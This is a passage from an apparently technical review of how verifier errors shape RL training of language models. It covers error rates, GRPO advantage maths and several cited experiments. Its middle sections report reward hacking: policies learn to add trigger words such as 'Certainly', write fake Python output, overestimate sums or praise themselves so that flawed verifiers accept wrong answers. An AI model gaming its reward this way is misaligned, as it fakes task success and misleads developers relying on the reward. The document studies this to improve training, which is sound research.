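| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts, and the gains were roughly proportional to J. At J = 0.7 the policy achieved 73% of the clean run's gain, and at J = 0.3 it achieved 40% or 23%, depending on the type of error.

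Training ended after two passes through the data, so the experiment doesn't test whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about this.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation predicts. At the starting accuracy, the equation predicts a rate of change about an eighth of that for the run with J = 0.3 and only false rejections. Yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points, while that run gained 3.2. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer programs, which exceed the length limit and receive no reward even when they would have been right. This would add false rejections and push J further below zero.

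### Why equal J does not mean equal speed

The two runs with J = 0.3 should learn at different speeds because the standard deviation of their rewards, σ(p), differs. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, a verifier that makes only false rejections accepts 3.8% of all answers, so σ(p) is 0.19 and J/σ(p) is 1.56. A verifier that makes only false acceptances accepts 74% of answers, so σ(p) is 0.44 and J/σ(p) is 0.68. By this measure, learning starts 2.3 times faster with false rejections.

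This is because GRPO gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage when few others in its group are rewarded. If the verifier makes only false rejections, accepted answers are rare and always right, so correct answers get a large advantage. With only false acceptances, five in six accepted answers are wrong, and acceptance hardly distinguishes an answer from the rest of its group.

The order reverses for a strong policy, and false rejections slow learning more than false acceptances. At an accuracy of 87.2%, J/σ(p) is 0.68 with only false rejections and 1.56 with only false acceptances. Most answers are right, so a rejection is more informative than an acceptance. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, every answer it rejects is wrong, but if it rejects 70% of right answers, most of its rejections are mistakes. The two errors slow learning equally at an accuracy of 50%.

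| Policy's accuracy | J/σ(p), only false rejections | J/σ(p), only false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | 1.56 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 87.2% | 0.68 | 1.56 |

These figures assume very large groups and change considerably with groups of eight. When the verifier accepts only 3.8% of answers, about 73% of groups of eight receive no reward, and the policy learns nothing from them. With only false acceptances, about 9% of groups have identical rewards. The advantage of a lone accepted answer is also limited to 2.65 in a group of eight, whereas the formula assumes about 5. Averaging over all groups of eight reduces the two figures from 1.56 and 0.68 to about 0.75 and 0.60. At this accuracy, false rejections still slow learning less than false acceptances do, but only by a factor of 1.25.

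This agrees with the direction of the result, though the gap in the experiment was only 1.4 points, or about eight of the 594 problems. The calculation is also crude because it uses the policy's average accuracy, while the equation applies to each problem separately. A policy that averages 12.8% may solve some problems most of the time and many problems never.

Rad and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the end of training, when few wrong answers remain. The share of wrong answers then falls in proportion to 1/t² (where t is training time) if the verifier makes no false rejections, and in proportion to 1/t if it makes some. This follows correctly from the equation, but it predicts faster learning with the verifier that makes only false acceptances, which did worse in their experiment. It also describes a policy that is almost always right, and theirs was never right more than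 21% of the time. The evidence for their warning that false acceptances are "especially dangerous" therefore comes from a weak policy on hard problems, and their own theory gives the opposite ranking for a strong one.

### A study with the opposite ranking

False rejections appear to do more harm than false acceptances in experiments by Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), reported in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They varied each error rate from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 points and used 8, 16 or 32 answers per question. They ran each of the 108 resulting combinations once per model, for one pass through the data.

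Mitsuhashi and colleagues then fitted a quadratic surface to the results and concluded that false rejections lower accuracy steadily, while a moderate rate of false acceptances helps. Their fitted equations support a much weaker claim, because for the larger model they predict nearly the same benefit from both errors. Predicted accuracy rises by about 8 points as false rejections increase from 0% to 27% with no false acceptances, and by about 9 points as false acceptances increase from 0% to 30% with no false rejections.

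The benefit may come from the quadratic shape of the fitted surface. Accuracy drops steeply as both error rates approach 50%, because J is then close to zero. A quadratic fitted to both this drop and a fairly flat region elsewhere can curve upward between them, even if the measurements don't. Measured accuracy was generally higher when the error rates were lower.

The equations also rank the two errors differently for the two models. The table gives the predicted change in accuracy, compared with a correct verifier, when one error rate is 50% and the other is zero, so J is 0.5 in every case.

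| Model and measure | Only false acceptances | Only false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, end of training | +4.9 points | +2.6 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters, best point in training | +5.8 points | +3.6 points |
| 0.5 billion parameters, end of training | −14.1 points | −9.7 points |
| 0.5 billion parameters, best point in training | −5.8 points | −4.8 points |

False rejections do slightly more harm to the larger model, and false acceptances do more harm to the smaller one. One hypothesis that fits both this result and the Python experiment is that which error does more harm depends on the policy's accuracy, as the equation predicts. With a correct verifier, the fitted accuracy at the end of training is 61% to 68% for the larger model, depending on the number of answers per question, and 40% to 53% for the smaller one. The larger model probably spent more of its training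 above 50% accuracy, where false rejections should do more harm.

This is only a hypothesis. Mitsuhashi and colleagues don't state the models' accuracy before training, each combination was run only once, and differences of two or three points could easily be chance. A proper test would start from several copies of one model with different accuracies, train each separately with only false rejections and with only false acceptances at the same J, and repeat every run several times.

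### When errors strike whole groups

Reversing every verdict on some questions can do surprisingly little harm to training. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO. They reversed the verdict on every answer to a randomly chosen share of the questions. The model's score on MATH-500 began at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with correct verdicts, compared with 72.02% when 40% of questions had reversed verdicts. Training failed at 50%.

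Reversing 40% of verdicts makes both error rates 40%, so J is only 0.2. The theory predicts learning at about a fifth of the normal speed, yet the model came within four points of the clean result in 150 steps. Lv and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them still teaches the model something.

To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". The model reached 70.21% before its responses grew so long that they hit the length limit. This supports their explanation, but it also makes the main result less informative about verifiers. If a reward that ignores correctness can produce 70%, most of the improvement from 5% requires very little information about which answers are right, though the failure at 50% suggests that the model needed some.

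Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of distributing the same number of errors. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on simple Python problems, each with three unit tests, and sampled 16 programs per problem. The reward was the share of tests passed. In each case they flipped test results with a probability of 10%:

- each result separately
- all three results for one program
- the results of one test for all 16 programs
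- every result for the whole group

The average reward of a program is the same in all four cases, and J is 0.8 in each. The table shows the best score on held-out problems, measured as the average share of tests passed. Most settings had only one or two runs.

| Errors | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Whole group flipped | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test flipped for all programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
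| One program's results flipped | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result flipped separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected the whole group did less harm in both models. When every result in a group flips, each program's advantage keeps its size but changes sign. At a flip rate of 10%, the policy receives the correct update nine times out of ten and the exact opposite once, so the average update is 80% of the correct one.

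Separate flips can also give equally good programs different rewards. If all 16 programs are equally good, flipping the whole group keeps their rewards equal. But if each program's results have a 10% chance of being flipped, at least one of the 16 will be flipped 81% of the time, and GRPO will then reinforce some programs over others for no reason. These updates cancel out on average, but they add randomness to training. This is probably part of why separate errors harm training more, though Plesner and colleagues did not test this explanation.

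When whole groups were flipped at higher rates, Qwen3 8B's average score late in training stayed within one point of the clean result up to 20% and within about two points at 30%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. The model's best score fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. Even at 50%, where the test results carried no information, the model improved from 0.487 to 0.599. Programs without a properly marked code block lost 0.25 whether or not the test results were flipped, so the model could still learn the required format.

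Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal error rates, but this experiment can't show which error is worse. For each group, they decided at random whether to reject all right results and, separately, whether to accept all wrong ones. If only the right results are rejected, every program receives 0. If only the wrong results are accepted, every program receives 1. The rewards are identical in both cases, so the model learns nothing from the group. If both errors happen, the advantages change sign, and if neither happens, they are correct. A false rejection rate of 50% with a false acceptance rate of 15% therefore gives the same mix of training signals as 15% with 50%, apart from a negligible effect of the format penalty.

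The two runs with these rates nevertheless had best scores of 0.860 and 0.886. Since the signals had the same distribution, the 2.6-point difference roughly measures how much single runs vary by chance. It exceeds the differences between the two errors in the larger model on GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi cite Plesner and colleagues for the advice to put precision first, but the revised paper states that its results don't support a general preference.

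### When noise lowers the final accuracy

The prediction that noisy training eventually catches up assumes unlimited training, but real training is limited. In the Python experiment, training with J = 0.7 left the score 2.2 points lower after two passes through the data. A developer who stops there gets the lower score, whether or not further training would have recovered those points.

Sampling more answers per question recovers part of the loss. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that their larger model did better with 64 answers per question and both error rates at 30% than with 4 answers and a correct verifier. But this takes 16 times as many answers, and training with a correct verifier also improves with more answers per question. They conclude that computing power can't replace a good verifier. Their experiment doesn't refute the theory, because the theory concerns what happens as training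 continues, and they increased the number of answers per question while keeping training to one pass.

A more basic limit comes from the KL penalty, which many training systems use to keep the policy close to a reference model, usually the policy before training. Rad and colleagues add a term to their equation that pulls p back toward the reference model's share of wrong answers, p_ref:

−β × p(1 − p) × [log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p_ref / (1 − p_ref))]

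Here β is the strength of the penalty. The policy now stops improving where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. Random errors weaken the reward's effect but not the penalty's, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy, and further training doesn't help.

Suppose that the reference model is right 12.8% of the time and η is 20 times β. With a correct verifier, the simple equation settles at an accuracy of about 94%. With J = 0.3, it settles at about 85% if all errors are false acceptances and about 73% if all are false rejections. False rejections do more harm at the end, the reverse of the start, because the policy is now right most of the time. Mitsuhashi and colleagues used a small KL penalty, which may have contributed to the harm from false rejections in their larger model.

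The largest losses from random errors that Gupta and Joshi report come from the study by El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a fixed number of passes and a KL penalty. Losses in that study ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study also omitted clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the result under noise by about 6 points. The training setup can therefore account for part of a loss that seems to come from the verifier alone.

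Weaker models tolerate less noise, which the equation doesn't account for. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when 30% of questions had reversed verdicts, even though J was 0.4. Size doesn't explain this, since Qwen2.5-3B was about as robust as Qwen2.5-7B. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning ability, as the Llama model also learned less from correct verdicts.

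Rahman, Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) when they replaced some reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. These errors are systematic because they always reward the same mistake, so J is a poor guide to their effect. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the references replaced. Llama models in the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph problems, deteriorated when 50% or more were replaced.

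The difference seems to come from what a model learned before reinforcement learning. Llama's reward during training on mathematics was almost the same regardless of how many reference answers were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the answers it was given. Rahman and colleagues then trained the base version of Llama3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. This model improved even with 70% of reference answers replaced, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not.

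### Gains from random rewards

In a few experiments, Qwen models have improved even when the reward carried no information (J = 0), where the theory predicts no systematic change. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

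Researchers disagree about the cause. The study that reported the gains attributes them to clipping. A common setting stops reinforcing a word once its probability has risen by 20% in one update, and stops discouraging it once its probability has fallen by 20%. A probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, so the limit never stops its increases, but it does stop its decreases. With random rewards, increases and decreases would balance without clipping, so clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already prefers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, which happens to work well on mathematics problems.

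Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On problems it could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that strong models from other families can also gain from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

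Contamination seems to be the best-supported explanation, because it explains why the gains faded on a newer test and why Llama didn't share them. But it doesn't easily explain the gains in other model families, and there may be more than one cause.

A related claim, that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong reference answers, has become less credible. In a post about a paper by Zhu and Kang, the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that many of the supposedly wrong answers in earlier work were right. With more carefully checked wrong answers, test accuracy fell by more than 9%. Gupta and Joshi add that in one set of supposedly wrong labels, which researchers had built from a model's own mistakes, 16.4% were right.

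The dispute matters for any report that a Qwen model tolerates a noisy verifier, because some of the model's improvement may not come from the verdicts. A training run with J = 0 in the same setup measures that part. Rad and colleagues included one, and it gained 0.6 points on Python problems, so their noisy verifiers account for most of the gains at J = 0.3. Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is the riskiest combination for such experiments, because random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did.

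## Systematic errors that delay, stall or destroy training

A policy can learn to avoid or cause a verifier's errors if they depend on a property of the answer other than its correctness, such as its format or wording, but not if they are random. That property is the error's trigger. As training makes the trigger rarer or more common, the verifier's error rates change.

A verifier might accept every right answer but also any wrong answer that contains the word "Certainly". If 5% of the policy's wrong answers contain the word at first, the false acceptance rate is 5% and J is 0.95, which would be nearly harmless if the errors were random. But if the policy then learns to begin every answer with "Certainly", the verifier accepts everything, so the false acceptance rate reaches 100%, J falls to zero and learning stops.

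Unlike false acceptances, false rejections usually become less common during training. If a verifier rejects right answers in one format, only right answers in other formats earn a reward, so training discourages the rejected format.

### An experiment with planted errors

The most detailed study of these effects is *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, planting an error in an otherwise correct verifier. Because a program can check these sums exactly, they could track both the average reward the flawed verifier gave (the verifier reward) and the average reward a correct verifier would have given (the oracle reward) during training.

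Each training step used 64 new sums with four answers to each, and most runs lasted 500 steps. The sums were hard enough that both models began with about 20% right, and training with a correct verifier raised this to about 90%. The table gives each model's accuracy after training on 500 new sums, with 16 attempts at each. In a delay, the oracle reward rises more slowly than in a run with a correct verifier but ends up close to it. In a plateau, it rises and then levels off too low, and in a collapse it eventually falls.

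| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
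| Accepts wrong answers within 100% of the truth | 66.9% | 50.8% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Qwen gained less in the plateau runs than the table suggests. The table's figures come from sampling at temperature 1, which leaves a lot of randomness in the model's choice of words. At temperature 0.6, the untrained model already got 53.3% right. Training tends to make a model's output less random, which may account for much of the rise to between 64% and 69%.

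The plateaus also differ in whether the policy lost the ability to solve some sums. After training with the "Certainly" error, Qwen solved 90.0% of the sums at least once in 16 attempts, almost the same as the 91.0% after training with a correct verifier. It could still do the sums, but less consistently. OLMo solved 75.8% at least once before training but only 68% to 70% after training with the near-miss errors, even though its average accuracy rose.

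### False rejections that the policy can avoid

The rejected format was the LaTeX code that puts a formula on its own line, which the models often used when they trained with a correct verifier. If two of four answers are right and only one of those two uses the code, the verifier accepts only the right answer without it. That answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three get −0.58, so the policy moves toward right answers without the code. Once the policy stops using the format, the verifier makes no more errors and training continues normally.

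Both models finished within half a point of the run with a correct verifier. Rejecting a random half of the right answers lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points, since the model had no way to avoid those rejections. But models don't always recover from a format error within 500 steps. When Egashira and colleagues reversed the rule and rejected right answers that lacked the code, OLMo finished at 84.6%, about nine points below the run with a correct verifier, while Qwen lost only half a point.

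In another experiment, the verifier made a much larger error, rejecting every right answer that a language-detection program classified as English. The false rejection rate began close to 100%, but the few right answers that were accepted were enough to start the learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words, which confused the detection program. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than in the format experiment. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed these habits.

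The policy needs some right answer that the verifier accepts. If a verifier rejects every answer in a subject, including the right ones, the policy gets no training signal there, so its accuracy in that subject can at best plateau. Egashira and colleagues argue this from how the algorithm works, without an experiment, but it follows directly from the formula for the advantage.

Some real errors may lie between these extremes, because the question can determine the form of the answer. For example, if the answer is √2 and the verifier can't read square roots, the policy has few other ways to write it. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured the correlation between rule-based verifiers' errors within groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. It was 0.53 overall, about 0.69 for answers with square roots and close to zero for answers with units. However,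 hard questions could also cause errors to cluster, and Xin doesn't separate the two causes.

### A smaller error that does more harm

The near-miss verifiers accepted a wrong answer if its relative error was below a limit. The correct answer to the example sum is 79.637, so a limit of 10% accepts anything between about 71.67 and 87.60. The false acceptance rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, so the reward no longer trained the policy to be more exact. Widening the limit tenfold led to a further loss of only two to four points, probably because the narrower limit was already easy to meet.

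Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the correct answer or only below it. Both versions did more harm than the full range, especially to OLMo, whose training could collapse instead of levelling off.

This result is the strongest evidence against judging a verifier by its average error rates. The two-sided verifier accepts every wrong answer that the one-sided verifier accepts, so on any fixed set of answers, the one-sided verifier's false acceptance rate is lower or equal and its J is higher or equal. Comparing these measures on a test set therefore could not have identified the one-sided verifier as the worse choice for training.

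This probably happens because a one-sided range rewards the policy for centering its answers away from the true value. As a rough illustration, a policy's answers might follow a bell curve around its target, with a standard deviation of 5% of the true value.

| Accepted range | Policy aims at the truth | Policy aims 5% too high |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% below to 10% above | 95% accepted | 84% accepted |
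| From the truth to 10% above | 48% accepted | 68% accepted |

The policy does best by aiming for the true answer under the two-sided range, but under the one-sided range it gains about 20 points of reward by overestimating. A policy that always calculated exactly would earn the full reward from either verifier, so the incentive to overestimate exists only while the policy still makes mistakes. These models began with about 80% of their answers wrong. Any policy that is often slightly wrong faces a similar incentive, even though language models' arithmetic errors don't follow a bell curve.

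### Conditional advantage

The two words had such different effects because they changed the rest of the answer to different degrees. The model trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. The model trained with "python" wrote something resembling a Python program, followed by an invented output. For the sum whose answer is 79.637, it gave about −33.05.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage. They calculate each answer's advantage from the verdicts of a correct verifier, then average it over the answers that contain the trigger:

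conditional advantage = sum of the true advantages of answers with the trigger / number of answers with the trigger

It is positive if answers with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse. The following hypothetical group has eight answers, two of which are correct.

| Answer | Right? | True advantage | Contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +1.73 | "Certainly" |
| 2 | Yes | +1.73 | Neither word |
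| 3 | No | −0.58 | "Certainly" |
| 4 | No | −0.58 | "python" |
| 5 to 8 | No | −0.58 each | Neither word |

The conditional advantage of "Certainly" is (1.73 − 0.58) / 2, or +0.58, and that of "python" is −0.58. Yet a verifier that accepts any answer containing "Certainly" has the same error rates here as one that accepts any answer containing "python". Each accepts both right answers and one of the six wrong ones, so J is 0.83 for both.

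Training would still affect accuracy differently with the triggers "Certainly" and "python". The verifier rewards every answer that contains the trigger, but it rewards other answers only if they are right, so the policy tends to use the trigger more often. Learning stops once every answer contains it. The policy's accuracy then depends on how well it calculates in the style that comes with the trigger. It calculates fairly well in the "Certainly" style but almost never gets the right answer in the "python" style.

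### How the starting frequency matters

To test the idea on more triggers, Egashira and colleagues collected 9,216 answers from untrained OLMo and looked for sequences of three tokens that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained 51 copies of the model, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing one of these phrases. Conditional advantage was positive for 29 of the phrases and negative for 22. Four examples show the pattern:

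| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Plateau |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Plateau |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Collapse |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Close to a correct verifier |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads even if it is fairly rare at first, because right answers tend to contain it and training reinforces right answers anyway. The policy then satisfies the verifier without improving further. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage has to be common at the start to do damage. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering. "Let me verify" disappeared as the model learned to get the sums right without it.

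Gupta and Joshi summarise this by saying that the drop in accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the starting frequency. The four examples don't support using this product alone. It is about −0.017 for "reason step by" (final reward 0.02), −0.008 for "let me verify" (0.89), +0.011 for "add the first" (0.72) and +0.033 for "to the result" (0.68). The sign of the conditional advantage has to be considered separately from the starting frequency.

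The starting frequency is also central to a simple model in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which divides accepted answers into right ones and wrong ones, called hacks. When hacks made up half of the accepted answers at the start, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout the recorded part of training. When they made up a tenth, both rose throughout. According to the paper, the same record of verdicts is compatible with different true accuracies, so a developer can't tell from the verifier reward alone which case applies.

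The rule for phrases works less well for single words, as Egashira and colleagues acknowledge. They report that complete collapse can begin with a very low false acceptance rate, although under the rule a rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage should fade. The phrases also covered a narrow range of frequencies, and the study gives no threshold that separates rare from common, so the rule describes these runs better than it predicts new ones. Applying it would require a sample of answers with correct verdicts, which is affordable, and knowledge of the trigger, which developers often lack.

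The number of questions a trigger works on probably matters too. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that reward hacking increased when the same hack worked on more of the prompts, and that this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. Normally one set of parameters produces all the answers, so reinforcing a habit on one question makes it more likely on others. The planted words worked on every sum, so they are close to a worst case.

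### Triggers that only sometimes work

A trigger does much less damage if it only sometimes causes a false acceptance. When "python" caused one 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about 100 steps, and ended below the level of a run with a correct verifier. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word, and training was almost normal.

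Conditional advantage comes from correct verdicts and doesn't depend on how often the flawed verifier errs, so the result at 50% can't be due to a conditional advantage that was too low, contrary to what Gupta and Joshi claim. The result is better explained by how often each strategy is rewarded. Invented code is rewarded half of the time, so ordinary calculation becomes the better strategy once more than half of its answers are right. At 80%, ordinary calculation has to reach a much higher accuracy before it is rewarded more often than invented code, and Qwen reached only 85.6% even with a correct verifier.

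Some triggers are also hard for the policy to produce reliably. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length was within a certain interval, the false acceptance rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only slower. But when the interval was wide, or near the length that the policy's answers would have had anyway, the rate rose to about 50% and accuracy levelled off lower.

### Mixing in a correct verifier

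A correct verifier may take too many resources to use at every step, but it could still be used at some of them. Egashira and colleagues tested this by switching to the correct verifier once every 10 or every 2 steps.

Using the correct verifier every 10 steps made the plateaus more like delays. With the "python" error, training still collapsed, though slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse required using the correct verifier every second step. So the most damaging errors also require the largest number of correct verdicts to counteract them, and a developer can't tell from the initial error rates which kind of error is present.

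Even when the method worked, it usually didn't remove the trigger. The models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the false acceptance rate still rose to 100%. Once the flawed verifier accepts every answer, its steps have no effect, and the policy learns only from the steps with the correct verifier. A run without the flawed verifier's steps might have done as well with less computation, and comparing the two would show whether the flawed verifier contributed anything. The remaining trigger also makes the flawed verifier useless for screening the policy's answers after training, because it would accept all of them.

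### The same error in different models

Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with three random seeds, two other training algorithms, and OLMo3-32B, and the pattern mostly held. OLMo3-32B trained for only 250 steps, but it also had delays, plateaus and a collapse with the same errors as the smaller models. Increasing model size to 32 billion parameters therefore doesn't seem to prevent these problems.

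Earlier training matters more. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the error that destroyed the other models did not affect it. With "Certainly", its accuracy levelled off much lower than that of the untuned models. With near misses, it collapsed at every limit the researchers tried except the smallest, 0.01%. The researchers suggest that the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them encouraged no further improvement. That would explain a plateau, but not why accuracy fell. A policy may drift when the reward does not favour an exact answer over a near miss.

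A trigger's conditional advantage can also change sign between models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in code helps it with mathematics, so "python" would probably cause a plateau in that model rather than a collapse.

Egashira and colleagues combined two errors in one verifier, which accepted any answer containing "Certainly" but gave no reward to answers in English. Qwen's training was only delayed, because the model switched to Chinese and therefore stopped using the English word. OLMo's training collapsed completely with the same verifier.

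### Beyond decimal sums

All of these results come from one simple arithmetic task with errors that the researchers designed, but experiments on other tasks have produced some of the same outcomes. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a verifier that checked only the format. Accuracy rose from 18.3% to 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in another, compared with 44.4% with a correct verifier, while 97% of the answers had the right format. About 93% of the wrong answers already had the right format before training, so J was close to zero from the start and the analysis of random errors would also predict little learning. The apparent plateau therefore doesn't show that systematic errors need a separate theory.

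Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) report a closer parallel to conditional advantage in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and health questions with a language model as the judge, and added 0.5 to the judge's score when a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good responses and below 1 if more common in bad ones.

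| Task and feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health, specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions, output structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy generally exploited a feature sooner if good responses tended to contain it. In two further runs it never exploited the feature, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the feature's rarity in those tasks. However, self-praise eventually spread even though it was associated with bad responses, whereas "let me verify" disappeared. The form of the reward may explain this difference. In the arithmetic experiment, a right answer already earned the maximum reward, so adding the trigger gained nothing. The judge's bonus, however, was added to the quality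 score, so even a good response earned more if it included self-praise.

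## What false rejection costs in practice

In the experiments with planted errors, both models learned to avoid a format that the verifier rejected. Real rule-based verifiers reject correct answers for many reasons at once, and some of those reasons depend on the question, which the policy can't change. The main harm is lost training signal, mostly on hard questions.

### An audit of rejected answers

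Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how many of a verifier's rejections were mistakes. They had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answer each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times. This collection has more than 250,000 mathematics problems with reference answers. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program, checked the model's answers and rejected about 226,000 that were in the required format. Two language models then compared the rejected answers with the reference answers and agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found that the language models had misjudged one.

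The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, as Gupta and Joshi report, although the abstract of *TinyV* presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The false rejection rate must be much lower. The model gave four answers to each of 250,000 problems, or about a million in all. If the verifier accepted nearly all the answers outside the audited rejections, and those answers were right, it rejected 87,000 of about 860,000 right answers, or 10%. The rate would be somewhat higher if many answers lacked the required format, since the audit left those out. Cai and colleagues' 10.4% and Huang and colleagues' 14% are similar.

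The share of rejections that are mistakes depends heavily on how often the policy is right. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. Mistakes make up 2% of its rejections if the policy is right 20% of the time, and 29% if the policy is right 80% of the time.

Xu, Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into seven classes. Differences in language were the most common, followed by formatting and notation.

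| Class | Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (1,2), (3,4) | {(1,2), (3,4)} |
| Choice of symbols | α, β | a, b |

A strict examiner would dispute some of these. For example, 85.71 is only approximately 600/7, and an angle of 18.8 needs a unit. The 38.5% therefore depends partly on how lenient the two language models were.

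### How much depends on the settings

Xin's audit, which applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, suggests that many false rejections would be easy to prevent. The table shows how many of the equivalent rewrites each verifier accepted and what caused most of its failures.

| Verifier | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison from *DeepSeekMath* | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
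| Exact, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced forms (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

The last two rows show the same software with different settings, which led to different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. A developer who reports only the verifier's name therefore leaves out settings that can matter more than the choice of software. A policy would face different error rates in training, because about half of the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation, and a policy's answers probably differ from the reference in other ways more often.

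False rejections also distort comparisons between finished models. Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard because the old mathematics checker was faulty (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025). According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average score on the hard mathematics test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

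### Groups with no reward

If a policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of containing no right answer. GRPO learns nothing from these groups, even with a correct verifier. If the verifier also rejects a random half of the right answers, each answer has only a 5% chance of a reward, and 66% of groups (0.95⁸) receive none. The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies.

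| Policy's accuracy | Groups with a right answer | Groups with a reward | Share of groups with a right answer that get no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 3.9% | 49% |
| 10% | 57% | 34% | 41% |
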